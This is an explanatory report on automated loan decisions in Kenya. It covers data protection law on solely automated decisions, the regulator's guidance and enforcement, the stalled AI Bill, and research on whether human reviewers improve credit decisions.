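Studies of other digital loans have had mixed results. In a lecture summarising the research, Suri reported that M-Shwari had no effect on total consumption, assets or employment, while a randomised trial in Nigeria found that digital loans improved people's sense of well-being. *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, by Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, compared people in Malawi just above and below a cut-off and found that access to digital loans did not harm their finances, even though the terms were often unclear.

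A newer study of Kenya by researchers from Harvard, Berkeley and two other universities found that digital loans raised borrowers' income and employment, according to The Standard's *Digital loans challenge credit norms, boost income*. This conflicts with the M-Shwari results, perhaps because the lenders, loan sizes or borrowers differed. The evidence that small automated loans help people through emergencies is stronger than the evidence that they make people richer.

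### High prices and harsh collection

Many complaints about digital credit in Kenya concern what happens after approval. Kim and Duvendack (2025) interviewed people in Kenya about exorbitant interest rates, deceptive marketing, invasions of privacy, blacklisting and debt collection so aggressive that it caused mental distress. Some of the lenders were unlicensed. Borrowers would have faced the same charges and collectors even if a loan officer had approved every loan.

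M-Shwari's fee of 7.5 percent for 30 days amounts to about 90 percent a year without compounding. In the M-Shwari study, interest was only 1.2 percent of borrowers' yearly spending because the loans were so small. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a senior government official who said that some digital lenders charge as much as 10 percent a day. At that rate, the interest equals the principal after ten days. Human review of applications would not change the rate.

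Automation contributes indirectly to these harms. Because automated decisions cost little, lenders can afford to lend to large numbers of new customers and cover the losses with income from those who repay. Collectors then pursue defaulters whom a lender with higher costs would have refused.

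## What does Kenyan data protection law already require?

The *Data Protection Act* (Kenya Law, 2019) has restricted solely automated decisions since November 2019, almost seven years before the central bank's warning. It applies to any organisation in Kenya that processes personal data, and to foreign ones that process data about people in Kenya. That includes banks, microfinance banks, savings cooperatives, credit reference bureaus and digital credit providers. The Act protects only individuals, so a market trader who borrows in her own name can rely on it, but a limited company cannot.

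### The right in section 35

Section 35(1) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or significantly affects them. Refusing a loan may have no legal effect, since nobody is entitled to credit, but it can significantly affect the applicant. An approved loan creates a debt, which is a legal effect, so the section covers approvals as well as refusals. The Act sets no minimum amount, but a lender could argue that refusing someone KSh 500 doesn't significantly affect them.

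Under section 35(2), the right does not apply if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract between the person and the company, if a law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards, or if the person has consented.

The exceptions remove only the right in section 35(1), so a lender that makes a solely automated decision with significant effects still has duties under the rest of the section. It must tell the applicant in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that the decision was solely automated. The applicant can then ask the lender to reconsider or to make a new decision that is not solely automated. The lender must consider any relevant information the applicant provides, comply with the request within a reasonable period, and tell the applicant in writing what it did and what the outcome was.

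An applicant who is refused may ask the lender either to reconsider or to make a new decision that is not solely automated. Only the second request guarantees that a person takes part, because the Act, read literally, would let a lender reconsider by running the same software again. The Act also says that the applicant may make her request "after a reasonable period" from receiving the notice. Parliament presumably meant within a reasonable period, since there is no obvious reason to make her wait.

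Section 35 does not require the lender to give reasons. The lender might satisfy the duty to notify by texting the applicant that software had refused the loan, without explaining why. Any duty to explain has to come from the regulations made under the Act.

### Do the exceptions cover loans?

Lenders would most naturally rely on the contract exception, but the word "necessary" in it is ambiguous. A lender can't enter into a loan contract without deciding on the application, so it could argue that every loan decision is necessary. That interpretation would leave borrowers with almost no right under section 35(1). On a narrower interpretation, the automation itself must be necessary, so a lender that could have used a loan officer doesn't qualify. The narrower interpretation is more plausible, because Parliament is unlikely to have created a right against automated decisions only to remove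 it for nearly all contracts.

Some phone loans might still qualify. Five minutes of an employee's time would use up the KSh 36 fee on a small M-Shwari loan, so a bank could reasonably say it can't offer such loans without automation. The argument is weaker for a loan of KSh 18,000, the average among digital credit providers, because a 7.5 percent fee would bring in KSh 1,350 and the same five minutes would cost less than 3 percent of that.

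The lender could reply that a fee isn't profit. In the invented example, the lender gained KSh 90 on average from the trader without a late repayment, and a KSh 36 review would take 40 percent of that. A court would have to decide how much extra cost makes automation necessary, and no Kenyan court appears to have done so for a loan.

Lenders can currently make little use of the exception for decisions that a law authorises, because Kenya does not seem to have a law that expressly permits automated loan decisions and sets out safeguards for borrowers. The central bank has also warned against loan decisions made by AI alone.

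The consent exception requires more than a ticked box in an app. Under the Act, consent must be free, specific and informed, people can withdraw it at any time, and the company must prove that they gave it. Under Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022), adopted in 2021 and brought into force in January 2022, consent is not free if the company presents it as a non-negotiable part of its terms, or if the person can't refuse without detriment. The company must also tell people about any automated decision-making before they consent.

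In its July 2026 guidance note on AI, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner goes further and considers consent unsuitable wherever a person must give it to get a service. A lender could object that the Act is milder. Under section 32, making a service conditional on consent is only one factor in judging whether the consent was free, and it counts only if the data is unnecessary for the contract. Still, a box that applicants must tick to get any loan is a weak basis for automating the decision. Consent would be much stronger if the lender offered a real choice, for example between a decision by software in seconds and one by a loan officer the next day, on the same terms.

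### Regulation 22 and impact assessments

Regulation 22 adds most of what section 35 leaves out. A lender that makes automated decisions must tell applicants that it does so, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the likely consequences. It must use appropriate statistical methods, prevent and correct errors, and process data in a way that eliminates discriminatory effects and bias. It must also ensure that applicants can obtain human intervention and express their point of view, which makes it hard for a lender to answer every complaint by rerunning the software.

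Lenders cannot meet some of these duties if they are taken literally, since even a good model makes errors. A regulator would have to judge whether the lender had done enough.

Section 31 requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to individuals, before it starts any high-risk processing. The company must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. Under regulation 49, high-risk processing includes automated decisions that use profiling or algorithms to determine access to services. A phone lender would probably meet other criteria too, such as processing data on a large scale or combining data from different sources.

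The company must submit the assessment to the Data Commissioner 60 days before processing begins. The Commissioner can recommend changes, but if the company hears nothing within 60 days, the regulations treat the assessment as approved and the company may start processing. The Commissioner can later audit whether the company is following the assessment.

A lender therefore already needs something close to advance approval for an automated lending system, which is one thing the central bank may have meant in September. However, the approval comes from a different regulator, and the lender can get it even if that regulator doesn't reply. Publishing the assessment is optional, so the public may never see it.

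### What the guidance note asks of lenders

The Commissioner's guidance note applies these rules to AI. The Act lets the Commissioner issue guidelines but doesn't give them the force of law, so a fine or an order to a lender would have to be based on a breach of the legislation. The note is best understood as the regulator's account of what the legislation means, and a court could disagree with it.

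The Commissioner classifies AI credit scoring as high-risk. A lender that uses it must carry out an impact assessment, provide a way to get human review, explain the main scoring factors on request, and regularly audit the model's output for bias. These duties apply to banks as well as digital credit providers, although the note's main example is a digital lender.

The invented lender, Jua Kali Credit, uses a model to decide who can borrow, based on applicants' mobile-money transactions and how they use their devices. Before it starts, it identifies a lawful basis for each use of data. The basis is the loan contract for application data and the company's legitimate interests for fraud checks, and it must weigh those interests in writing against those of applicants. It tests whether the model produces unjustified bad outcomes for particular groups and whether applicants would reasonably expect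 it to use this data. It tells applicants in its privacy notice that AI scores them, what kinds of data are involved, how important the score is, and that they have a right to human review of an adverse automated decision.

In this example, the contract matters under two sections of the Act. Section 30 requires a lawful basis for processing data, and the Commissioner accepts that a lender may use an applicant's financial data to take steps towards a loan contract. The contract exception in section 35 separately determines whether the lender may decide by machine alone. Jua Kali Credit could therefore be allowed to calculate a score but still need a loan officer to make the decision.

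The note is less clear about which data a lender may use. In one example, a lender that collects contact lists and social media activity breaks the rule against gathering more data than it needs. In a later example, a lender scores people using mobile transactions and "social metadata", and the Commissioner lists the lender's duties without objecting to the data. Jua Kali Credit's device data falls between ordinary financial records and social media. A cautious lender would want evidence that each type of data it collects improves its predictions. Nairobi developers who use fewer than 20 factors may find that evidence easier to produce than those who use hundreds.

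The Commissioner leaves the frequency and standards of bias audits to each company's written AI policy. The auditor can be an employee, and the note does not require companies to publish the findings. An audit for gender bias requires data on gender, which the Act treats as sensitive, along with ethnic origin and marital status. The Commissioner requires explicit consent or another specific legal basis for using sensitive data. Section 45 permits processing that is necessary to carry out a company's obligations, so a lender could cite its duty under regulation 22 to eliminate discrimination. This argument is reasonable, but the Commissioner has not endorsed it in the note, and a cautious legal department might prefer not to run the audit.

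**Explanations.** Jua Kali Credit must give the principal factors, but it does not have to name the comparison group. The choice of group determined whether the trader's main reason was her late repayment or her low inflow, so the lender could give either answer and comply.

Lenders must review the impact assessment before any material change to a model takes effect, but the Commissioner's note doesn't define a material change. This could cause problems for the large Kenyan bank that retrains its behavioural models every month. If each update required a new submission and a 60-day wait, every model would be two months out of date before the bank could use it. The Commissioner probably did not intend that for routine updates.

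A lender that sends applicants' data to a scoring company needs a written contract requiring the company to help with impact assessments and applicants' requests. If the scoring company also decides for itself why and how to use the data, as a startup that sells the same score to many lenders might, it has its own duties to the applicant.

### How the trader could use these rights

If the lender's notice gave only the trader's low inflow as the reason, she would not learn from it about the false late repayment on her record. But the Act gives her a right to see her personal data, which in the Commissioner's view includes the inputs to an AI system and the resulting score. She can therefore ask for the whole record instead of relying on the reasons the lender chose to give.

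If she finds the false repayment record, she can ask the lender to correct it and to stop using it while it checks. The Commissioner also expects lenders to review any score based on wrong data. If the lender has shared the record, it must take reasonable steps to tell the companies that received it.

| The trader's request | The lender's deadline |
|---|---|
| A copy of her data | 7 days |
| Correction of a false record | 14 days |
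| A pause in the use of a disputed record | 14 days |
| Reconsideration, or a new decision involving a person | "A reasonable period" |

The first three requests are free. Human review matters most to a person who needs money quickly, but it has no fixed deadline. If the lender delayed, the trader could complain to the Commissioner, who has 90 days to conclude an investigation. By then the trader will probably have borrowed elsewhere or gone without, though a correction would still help with her next application.

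### Does the law forbid decisions by AI alone?

Under the guidance note, companies must ensure that significant decisions, including those on credit, "are not made solely by automated means without meaningful human involvement". They must also tell people when they have made such a decision and offer human review afterwards. These two instructions are hard to follow together, because a lender that always obeyed the first would never need the second.

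On a strict reading, a person must take part in every significant loan decision before the applicant gets the result. This follows the plain words of the first instruction. The note's example of a fictional insurer, Sokoni Insurance, also gives this reading some support. Sokoni's model automatically declines suspicious claims, but a qualified employee must examine a declined claim afresh "before a final decision is communicated", which suggests that the model's answer is only provisional. FinBox, which sells software for keeping a person involved, adopts the strict reading in *What Kenya and Nigeria now require of AI in credit decisions* and tells lenders to involve a person in each material decision. Its article doesn't discuss the exceptions in the Act.

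On a lenient reading, a lender may let software decide as long as applicants know about it and can get a person to review the result. Most of the note's examples fit this reading better. Jua Kali Credit tells applicants about their right to challenge an adverse automated decision, so it evidently makes such decisions. In another example, a hospital's software automatically defers low-priority patients. The Commissioner faults the hospital for withholding the data, offering no human review and not telling a patient about the AI, but doesn't list the automation itself as a violation. The grounds for complaint at the end of the note likewise include automated decisions only if they are made "without providing a human review mechanism".

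The two instructions are consistent if the first states the general rule in section 35(1) of the Act and the second states the duties that remain when an exception applies. They look contradictory because the Commissioner omits the exceptions from the note's section on automated decisions. Guidance can't repeal part of a statute, so a lender that qualifies for an exception may decide by machine alone if it notifies applicants and reviews decisions on request. Other lenders need to involve a person in the decision from the start.

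| How the lender refuses a loan | Strict reading of the note | Lenient reading of the note | The Act with its exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses, with no human review available | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Software refuses, and a person reviews on request | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful only if an exception applies |
| A loan officer examines the case and decides | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

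The hypothetical bank would need 833 hours of staff time a day to examine every case, but only seven to examine appeals, so its costs depend heavily on how far the contract exception extends. The Act is the best guide to that, and it probably permits automation for the smallest loans, where a person's time would cost more than the loan earns. It offers less support for automating larger loans.

### A clerk who always follows the score

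A lender might try to avoid section 35 by having a clerk confirm each result. Whether this works depends on which definition of an automated decision applies. Regulation 22 defines it as one made "without any human involvement", so a lender could argue that the clerk's confirmation takes the decision outside the regulation. The Commissioner's guidance note defines it as one made without any *meaningful* human involvement, and a clerk who approves whatever the software recommends would not count as meaningful involvement.

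If a clerk has only a score and always follows it, the loan decision is best interpreted as solely automated under section 35 of the Act, because it is based on the score alone. The Act defines neither "solely" nor "automated processing". Regulation 22 has a narrower definition, but it shouldn't limit the right in section 35, because the Act is the higher authority and the definition applies only "in this regulation". The lender could still dispute whether it owes the additional duties in regulation 22, such as explaining the logic behind the decision.

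A regulator would also need to prove that the clerk had no real influence. A record of 10,000 decisions that all followed the score would be suspicious but not conclusive, because a conscientious employee could reach the same decision as a good model every time. It would help to know how long each case took, what information the clerk could see, and whether the clerk was allowed to disagree. The Commissioner tells companies to set standards for how much authority, competence and information their reviewers must have. If a clerk spent four seconds on each case and couldn't open the applicant's records, the lender would have trouble showing that it met these standards.

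The Commissioner's compliance checklist partly avoids the problem by calling for human review wherever AI makes or "significantly contribute[s] to" a decision about a person. That includes many cases where a person really does decide, with AI's help. The checklist is broader than section 35, so a lender could challenge it, but a lender that follows it would not have to argue about how much the clerk contributed. The European Union's highest court has gone further, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

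### Enforcement against lenders

By the end of September 2022, the Commissioner had received 1,030 complaints and admitted 555, of which 299 (54 percent) concerned digital lenders, according to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *ODPC to Audit 40 Digital Lenders and Issues Enforcement Notice* (2022). The Commissioner began auditing 40 digital lenders. The office also issued a *Guidance Note for Digital Credit Providers* (2024).

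In September 2023, the Commissioner fined three organisations a total of KSh 9,375,000. The fines ranged from KSh 1.85 million to KSh 4.55 million, and one went to a school, according to Clyde & Co's *Data protection compliance in Kenya* (2023). Mulla Pride, a digital credit provider behind the apps KeCredit and Faircash, was fined KSh 2,975,000. Switch TV reported that it had used names and contact details obtained from third parties to send threatening messages and make unwanted calls.

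Mulla Pride challenged its fine, but the High Court dismissed the petition in 2025. A few months later, the court upheld a KSh 2.6 million penalty against another digital lender, Ceres Tech, over three people's complaints about unsolicited promotional messages and calls, according to Business Daily's *Spam messaging, doxing*. Kenyans.co.ke's *Lenders Risk Paying Compensation for Sharing Clients’ Financial Data Without Consent* describes another decision by the Commissioner, on the disclosure of a customer's financial information during loan recovery.

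These cases concern the misuse of contact details and financial records. No reported case against a Kenyan lender appears to have been decided under section 35, and neither the Commissioner nor the courts seem to have ruled publicly on whether a lender may refuse a loan by automated means alone. There may be unpublished complaints about automated refusals, some of which lenders may have settled.

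Borrowers complain about harassment first because they know when they have received threatening messages and may have screenshots. An applicant who gets an instant refusal may not know that software made the decision, especially if the lender fails to send the notice that section 35 requires. Applicants who don't receive the notice are therefore less likely to complain that it is missing. The Commissioner can investigate without a complaint, so inspecting lenders' refusal messages would be a simple way to start enforcing the section.

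By 31 May 2025, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner had received 7,611 complaints, issued 247 determinations, 112 enforcement notices, 19 penalty notices and 134 compensation orders, and recommended 20 prosecutions, according to its *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025). Complaints had reached 9,061 by January 2026, allAfrica reported. By then, the office had issued 357 determinations, 134 enforcement notices and 20 penalty notices in total, according to Capital Business' *ODPC issues 184 compensation orders to data protection complainants* (2026). These national figures cover all industries and don't show how many cases involve lenders.

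In those eight months, the Commissioner ordered compensation 50 more times but issued only one more penalty notice. Overall, the Commissioner has issued about one penalty notice for every 450 complaints. Compensation is by far the more common financial sanction, but its legal basis is now in some doubt.

Section 65 of the Act entitles people to compensation for financial loss or distress but doesn't state who decides the amount. In November 2026, a High Court judge observed that the Act doesn't expressly give the regulator power to decide damages (Rijo, 2026, *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*). The court set aside a KSh 1.25 million award against a clinic because the clinic hadn't had a proper hearing, and the complaint returns to the regulator in January 2027. The judge's remark doesn't cancel awards against lenders, but it gives a lender facing a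 compensation order a reason to appeal.

The fines are small for a large lender. A penalty notice can fine a company at most KSh 5 million or 1 percent of its annual turnover for an infringement, whichever is *lower*. A company with a turnover of KSh 100 million would therefore face at most KSh 1 million. At the earlier staff cost of KSh 432 an hour, the invented bank would spend KSh 360,000 a day on having employees examine all 10,000 applications. The maximum fine would cover about two weeks of those reviews, so a bank that considered only the money might prefer to risk the fine.

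An enforcement notice could cost a company much more. Through a notice, the Commissioner can order the company to fix a violation within a set period of at least 21 days. Ignoring the order without a reasonable excuse is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to KSh 5 million, up to two years in prison, or both. For a digital credit provider without loan officers, an order to stop making solely automated decisions could threaten the whole business. The company could appeal to the High Court, which would have to interpret section 35.

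A new Commissioner may soon decide whether to bring such a case. In November 2026, Lydia Chelagat's nomination to succeed Immaculate Kassait was awaiting vetting by the National Assembly (Ngugi, 2026, *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya’s Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait*). If appointed, Chelagat could also revise the guidance note to state when the exceptions apply to loans.

### The stalled AI Bill

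New legislation is unlikely to settle these questions soon. The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu, had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October because the penalties were too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that a committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and wait for a national AI policy before legislating. The Senate makes the final decision. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), an entry in an online tracker of Kenyan bills, listed no recorded vote before the committee's rejection.

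Much of the bill would have repeated duties that lenders already have. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks of high-risk AI systems before using them, make the systems' decisions explainable and comply with the Data Protection Act. The bill associates finance and some other sectors with high risk, but a new AI Commissioner would classify the systems.

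The bill would require human oversight of critical decisions, with a way for a qualified person to intervene or override the system. But it leaves the definition of critical decisions to later regulations, so even if the bill had passed, a lender could not have told from it whether a KSh 18,000 loan counted.

Two other provisions would have changed more for lenders. Company directors and officers could face criminal liability if they knew their company was using a high-risk system without the required assessment and did not exercise due diligence. The maximum penalty would be a fine of KSh 5 million, two years in prison, or both. The AI Commissioner would also keep a public register of high-risk systems. If lending models counted as high-risk, the register would identify the lenders using them, which the central bank's survey does not do.

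## Does putting a person into the decision make it better?

Kenyan data protection law lets a refused borrower ask for human review, and the central bank's officials want people to keep overseeing lending models. The case for human involvement is that a reviewer sees facts the model lacks, notices its errors, takes responsibility for the outcome, and gives the borrower someone to appeal to. Researchers have tested the first two claims, in some studies with real loans. Responsibility and appeal might matter even if reviewers were no more accurate than the model.

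### Facts that the model lacks

The best evidence that people add useful facts comes from trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods to a business and lets it pay later. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers with a neural network and recommends a credit limit for each. The experiment covered 428 suppliers and almost 500,000 customers. On 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. The rest still saw only the recommendation.

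The researchers then compared how the two groups changed:

effect of the slider = (change among suppliers with it) − (change among suppliers without it)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all suppliers, such as a slow month for business. Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the model's recommendations by 18 percent more than the others, and their customers' late payments fell by 13 percent more. Total lending did not change noticeably, so the improvement came from suppliers moving credit between customers, through many small cuts and a few large increases.

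The improvement was mainly among private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it when the customer was a public company or a private one with such an account. Late payments got worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Suppliers with the slider also received more orders, so some may have knowingly accepted risky customers to win sales.

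The experiment followed payments for only two months. Many suppliers could already depart from the model before they had the slider, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

A small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, is a closer match for bank lending. Its loan officers made decisions alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model did so from 2021 to mid-2023, according to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a set of slides about the company. Since then, officers have decided after seeing the model's recommendation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that officers added more to profits when they used more soft information, meaning facts that are hard to record as numbers, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. A conference *Discussion* of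 the study notes that the officers' written comments covered matters such as a borrower's business prospects, support from family and the reasons for a lawsuit.

A Kenyan bank officer who has visited a workshop may know such things about its owner. An officer reviewing a phone loan of KSh 18,000 usually has the same data as the model and has never met the applicant. The premise that the officer has extra facts is therefore reasonable for business loans from banks and microfinance banks, but weak for most phone loans unless the lender pays someone to call the applicant.

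### Loan officers against a machine

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied what happens when a lender removes people entirely from the loan decision. One of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and kept its human underwriters. It randomly sent each application to the machine or to a person, with equal probability. The lender assigned about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships this way, which led to some 140,000 loans.

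The machine's loans did better on both of the lender's main measures. Their profitability was 2.7 percentage points higher than the 26.4 percent on loans approved by people, or about 10 percent higher in relative terms. Their default rate was 1.6 points lower, a relative drop of 6.8 percent. Its loans also carried more interest, by an average of 0.44 percentage points a year. The higher interest explains part of the extra profit and doesn't benefit borrowers. But it normally makes a loan harder to repay, so the lower default rate suggests that the machine also assessed risk better.

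Some of the underwriters' poor results came from their incentives. The lender had stricter rules for high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125 percent of the car's value. Lenders competed for these loans, and an underwriter could make a more attractive offer just below that limit. Underwriters approved riskier borrowers there and charged them less. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters'.

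The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the machine performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse than the machine as loans became riskier and more complex.

The findings on the car lender and the Credit2B suppliers seem to conflict because they come from tests of different things. The suppliers dealt with their customers regularly and could add what they had learned to a model's advice. The car lender's underwriters worked from applications that dealers sent in and made the whole decision themselves. No one in the car lender's experiment reviewed the machine's decisions, so it can't show whether a review would have helped. It does show that handing difficult cases to a person can make results worse if the person has no extra information and has a reason to approve the loan.

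### Noticing errors

A reviewer with no extra information might still catch an absurd result. The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises examples from several professions. In a 1999 study, flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

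People can also gradually stop using a model's output. Judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions in response to a new risk tool, then slowly returned to their old habits. Human review only adds delay if the reviewer always follows the model, but a reviewer who ignores it loses any accuracy it offers.

A reviewer also has to leave correct decisions alone. Suppose she examines 1,000 refusals, 50 of which rest on a false record, like the late repayment that belonged to the previous owner of the trader's phone number. She finds half of the 50 and corrects 25 mistakes. If she also overturns 5 percent of the 950 sound refusals, she makes about 48 new mistakes. In general, a review reduces the number of errors only if

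*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong decisions the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of right decisions she spoils. In this example she would have to spoil fewer than 2.6 percent of the sound refusals. The more accurate the model is, the more careful the reviewer has to be. (Counting errors treats them all as equally serious. A borrower who urgently needs money might disagree with the lender about that.)

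Training and instructions seem to improve loan officers' decisions. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when urged to question the AI's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). In some cases, disagreeing with the AI led to better outcomes for both lender and borrower. This is encouraging for Kenyan banks, because an instruction to be sceptical is easy to give. The experiment does not show that the effect lasts once officers are busy and time has passed since the instruction.

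Explanations are another possible remedy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment on parole decisions, in which participants decided more fairly when they saw information about the system's fairness along with its recommendations. But parole is very different from consumer credit, and the experiment measured automation bias by how often people agreed with the AI. That measure doesn't distinguish reviewers who agree after checking from those who agree out of habit. A better test for a lender is whether reviewers agree less often when the model is wrong.

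A lender could also warn reviewers when the model's prediction is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers how such a warning might affect a loan application. A reviewer may ignore it and confirm a doubtful refusal, or use the doubt as a reason to refuse an applicant whom the model would have approved. The warning is most likely to help applicants from groups with little past data if the model leans towards refusal and the reviewer knows something that supports approval. Reviewers seldom have such information about people applying for phone loans.

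### Reviewers who discriminate

Human reviewers, often proposed as a protection against biased models, have biases too. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested human review for the European Commission with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated.

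Participants followed the fair and the discriminatory system equally often, in about 55 percent of cases, so they evidently did not recognise the discriminatory advice as worse. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) described them as largely ignoring the systems' advice, and they tended to accept recommendations that suited their own prejudices. The EU Policy Lab (2025) later reported that the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it.

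This suggests that a lender worried about discrimination will reduce it more by fixing the model than by adding a reviewer. Jansen and colleagues also cite American research in which algorithmic lenders discriminated less than traditional ones. None of this research covers Kenya, where prejudices may concern ethnicity or home region and an applicant's name can reveal both. A Kenyan bank could remove one source of bias at almost no cost by hiding names from reviewers.

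### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, a specialist in algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that prescribe it. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do the job these policies give them. As a result, he says, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the person overseeing them.

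Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. He wrote about governments, but he and a co-author extended his warning about human oversight to companies in an op-ed described in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021). Their warning covered even "meaningful" human involvement.

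An experiment at a large European savings bank suggests why a person's presence can be reassuring regardless of what the person does. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker together. They were more likely to follow the joint advice, mainly because a person's involvement made it more appealing rather than because they thought it was better. Their trust benefited them in this experiment, but the same trust may lead a refused borrower to drop a justified complaint after hearing that "our team has reviewed your application."

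HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, however, concluded from a case study of lending that some cases need human judgment, especially ambiguous applications. Whether this is right depends on why the application is ambiguous. A person can help when a business owner's accounts look odd because of a family illness, since the owner can explain this in a conversation. But if an application is ambiguous only because its numbers conflict, the car-loan experiment suggests that a person will do worse than the machine.

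Defenders of oversight can also argue that Green's evidence comes from badly designed reviews. Lu's officers improved when told to think critically, and Credit2B's suppliers improved when they got a simple way to disagree. These results are evidence against the claim that people can never oversee a model, but they do little to weaken Green's proposal. He asks institutions to show that their reviews work, and these lenders did test theirs.

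The reply I find most persuasive concerns appeals.

A refused borrower can provide facts that neither the model nor a reviewer working alone would have. The trader knows when she bought her SIM card, and an officer who compares that date with the date of the late repayment can see that the record belongs to someone else. The officer needs only the new fact and permission to act on it, not better judgment than the model's. No Kenyan lender appears to publish how many refused applicants appeal or how many succeed, so this part of the case for human review rests more on reasoning than on data.

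The need to hold someone responsible is a weaker reason for having a person review every case, because the managers who choose the model and the cut-off are better people to hold to account than a clerk who confirms the model's results.

Green's worry only partly applies to Kenya. Kenyan law already requires impact assessments and statistical safeguards as well as human review, so a reviewer is not supposed to be the only protection. But the regulator has not visibly enforced the rules on automated lending, and a bank might find it easier to point to a reviewer than to prove its model is sound.

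### The 8.37 million loans

Whether human review is practical depends on the number of loans. Kevin Mutiso, chairman of the digital lenders' trade association, wrote in September that no credit officer had read the applications for the 8.37 million loans from licensed digital credit providers. He used the figure to show that models already make the decisions, not to argue against human review.

Mutiso did not date the figure, but it matches central bank data to May 2026, which allAfrica reported as 8.4 million loans worth KSh 150.56 billion. He put the number of lenders at 256, as did Kamau (2026) in *CBK Urges Kenyans to Report Illegal Loan Apps*, but this is probably four too high. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) put the number at 252 in July. Another 29 licences brought it to 281, according to Capital FM Kenya's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders,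 taking total to 281* (2026).

Figures for other dates suggest that the 8.4 million is not a running total since licensing began in 2022, although press reports describe the loans as "issued". The table combines these figures from allAfrica, both Capital FM Kenya reports (the second is *CBK* (2026)), HapaKenya (2026) and The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026).

| Date | Loans | Value | Description in the press |
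|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 6.74 million | KSh 110.1 billion | Outstanding |
| February 2026 | 7.5 million | KSh 133.5 billion | Facilitated |
| May 2026 | 8.4 million | KSh 150.56 billion | Issued |
| June 2026 | Not given | KSh 153.8 billion | Outstanding |
| August 2026 | 9.6 million | KSh 165.1 billion | Issued |

A running total of short loans would soon be many times larger than the amount outstanding, but the two kinds of figure form a single smooth series. The 8.37 million is therefore probably the number of loans open around the end of May 2026, although the central bank has not confirmed this. If so, the figure includes no repaid loans, and digital lenders' loans equal about 3 percent of the banks' loan book.

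Reviewing 8.37 million loans at ten minutes each would take about 1.4 million hours, or 775 person-years of 1,800 hours. Spread across 252 lenders, that is only about three full-time reviewers each for a year. But this estimate leaves out refused applications, and if 8.37 million is the number of loans open at one time, lenders make that many decisions again each time those loans are repaid and replaced.

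The next table uses the proportions from the invented bank, where software would refuse 40 percent of applicants, 10 percent fall close to the cut-off, and 2 percent of those refused appeal. At these rates, 8.37 million loans would come from 13.95 million applications. The last column is based on an assumed average loan length of three months, which gives four such rounds of lending a year.

| Cases that a person examines | Cases per round | Person-years per round | Full-time reviewers needed |
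|---|---|---|---|
| Every application | 13.95 million | 1,292 | 5,167 |
| Refusals | 5.58 million | 517 | 2,067 |
| Borderline cases | 1.40 million | 129 | 517 |
| Appeals | 0.11 million | 10 | 41 |

Reviewing every application would take more than 5,000 people, about two fifths of the clerical staff of all Kenyan banks in 2024. If the average loan lasted one month, it would take three times as many people. Mutiso is almost certainly right that officers do not read most of these applications, though the number of loans alone doesn't prove it.

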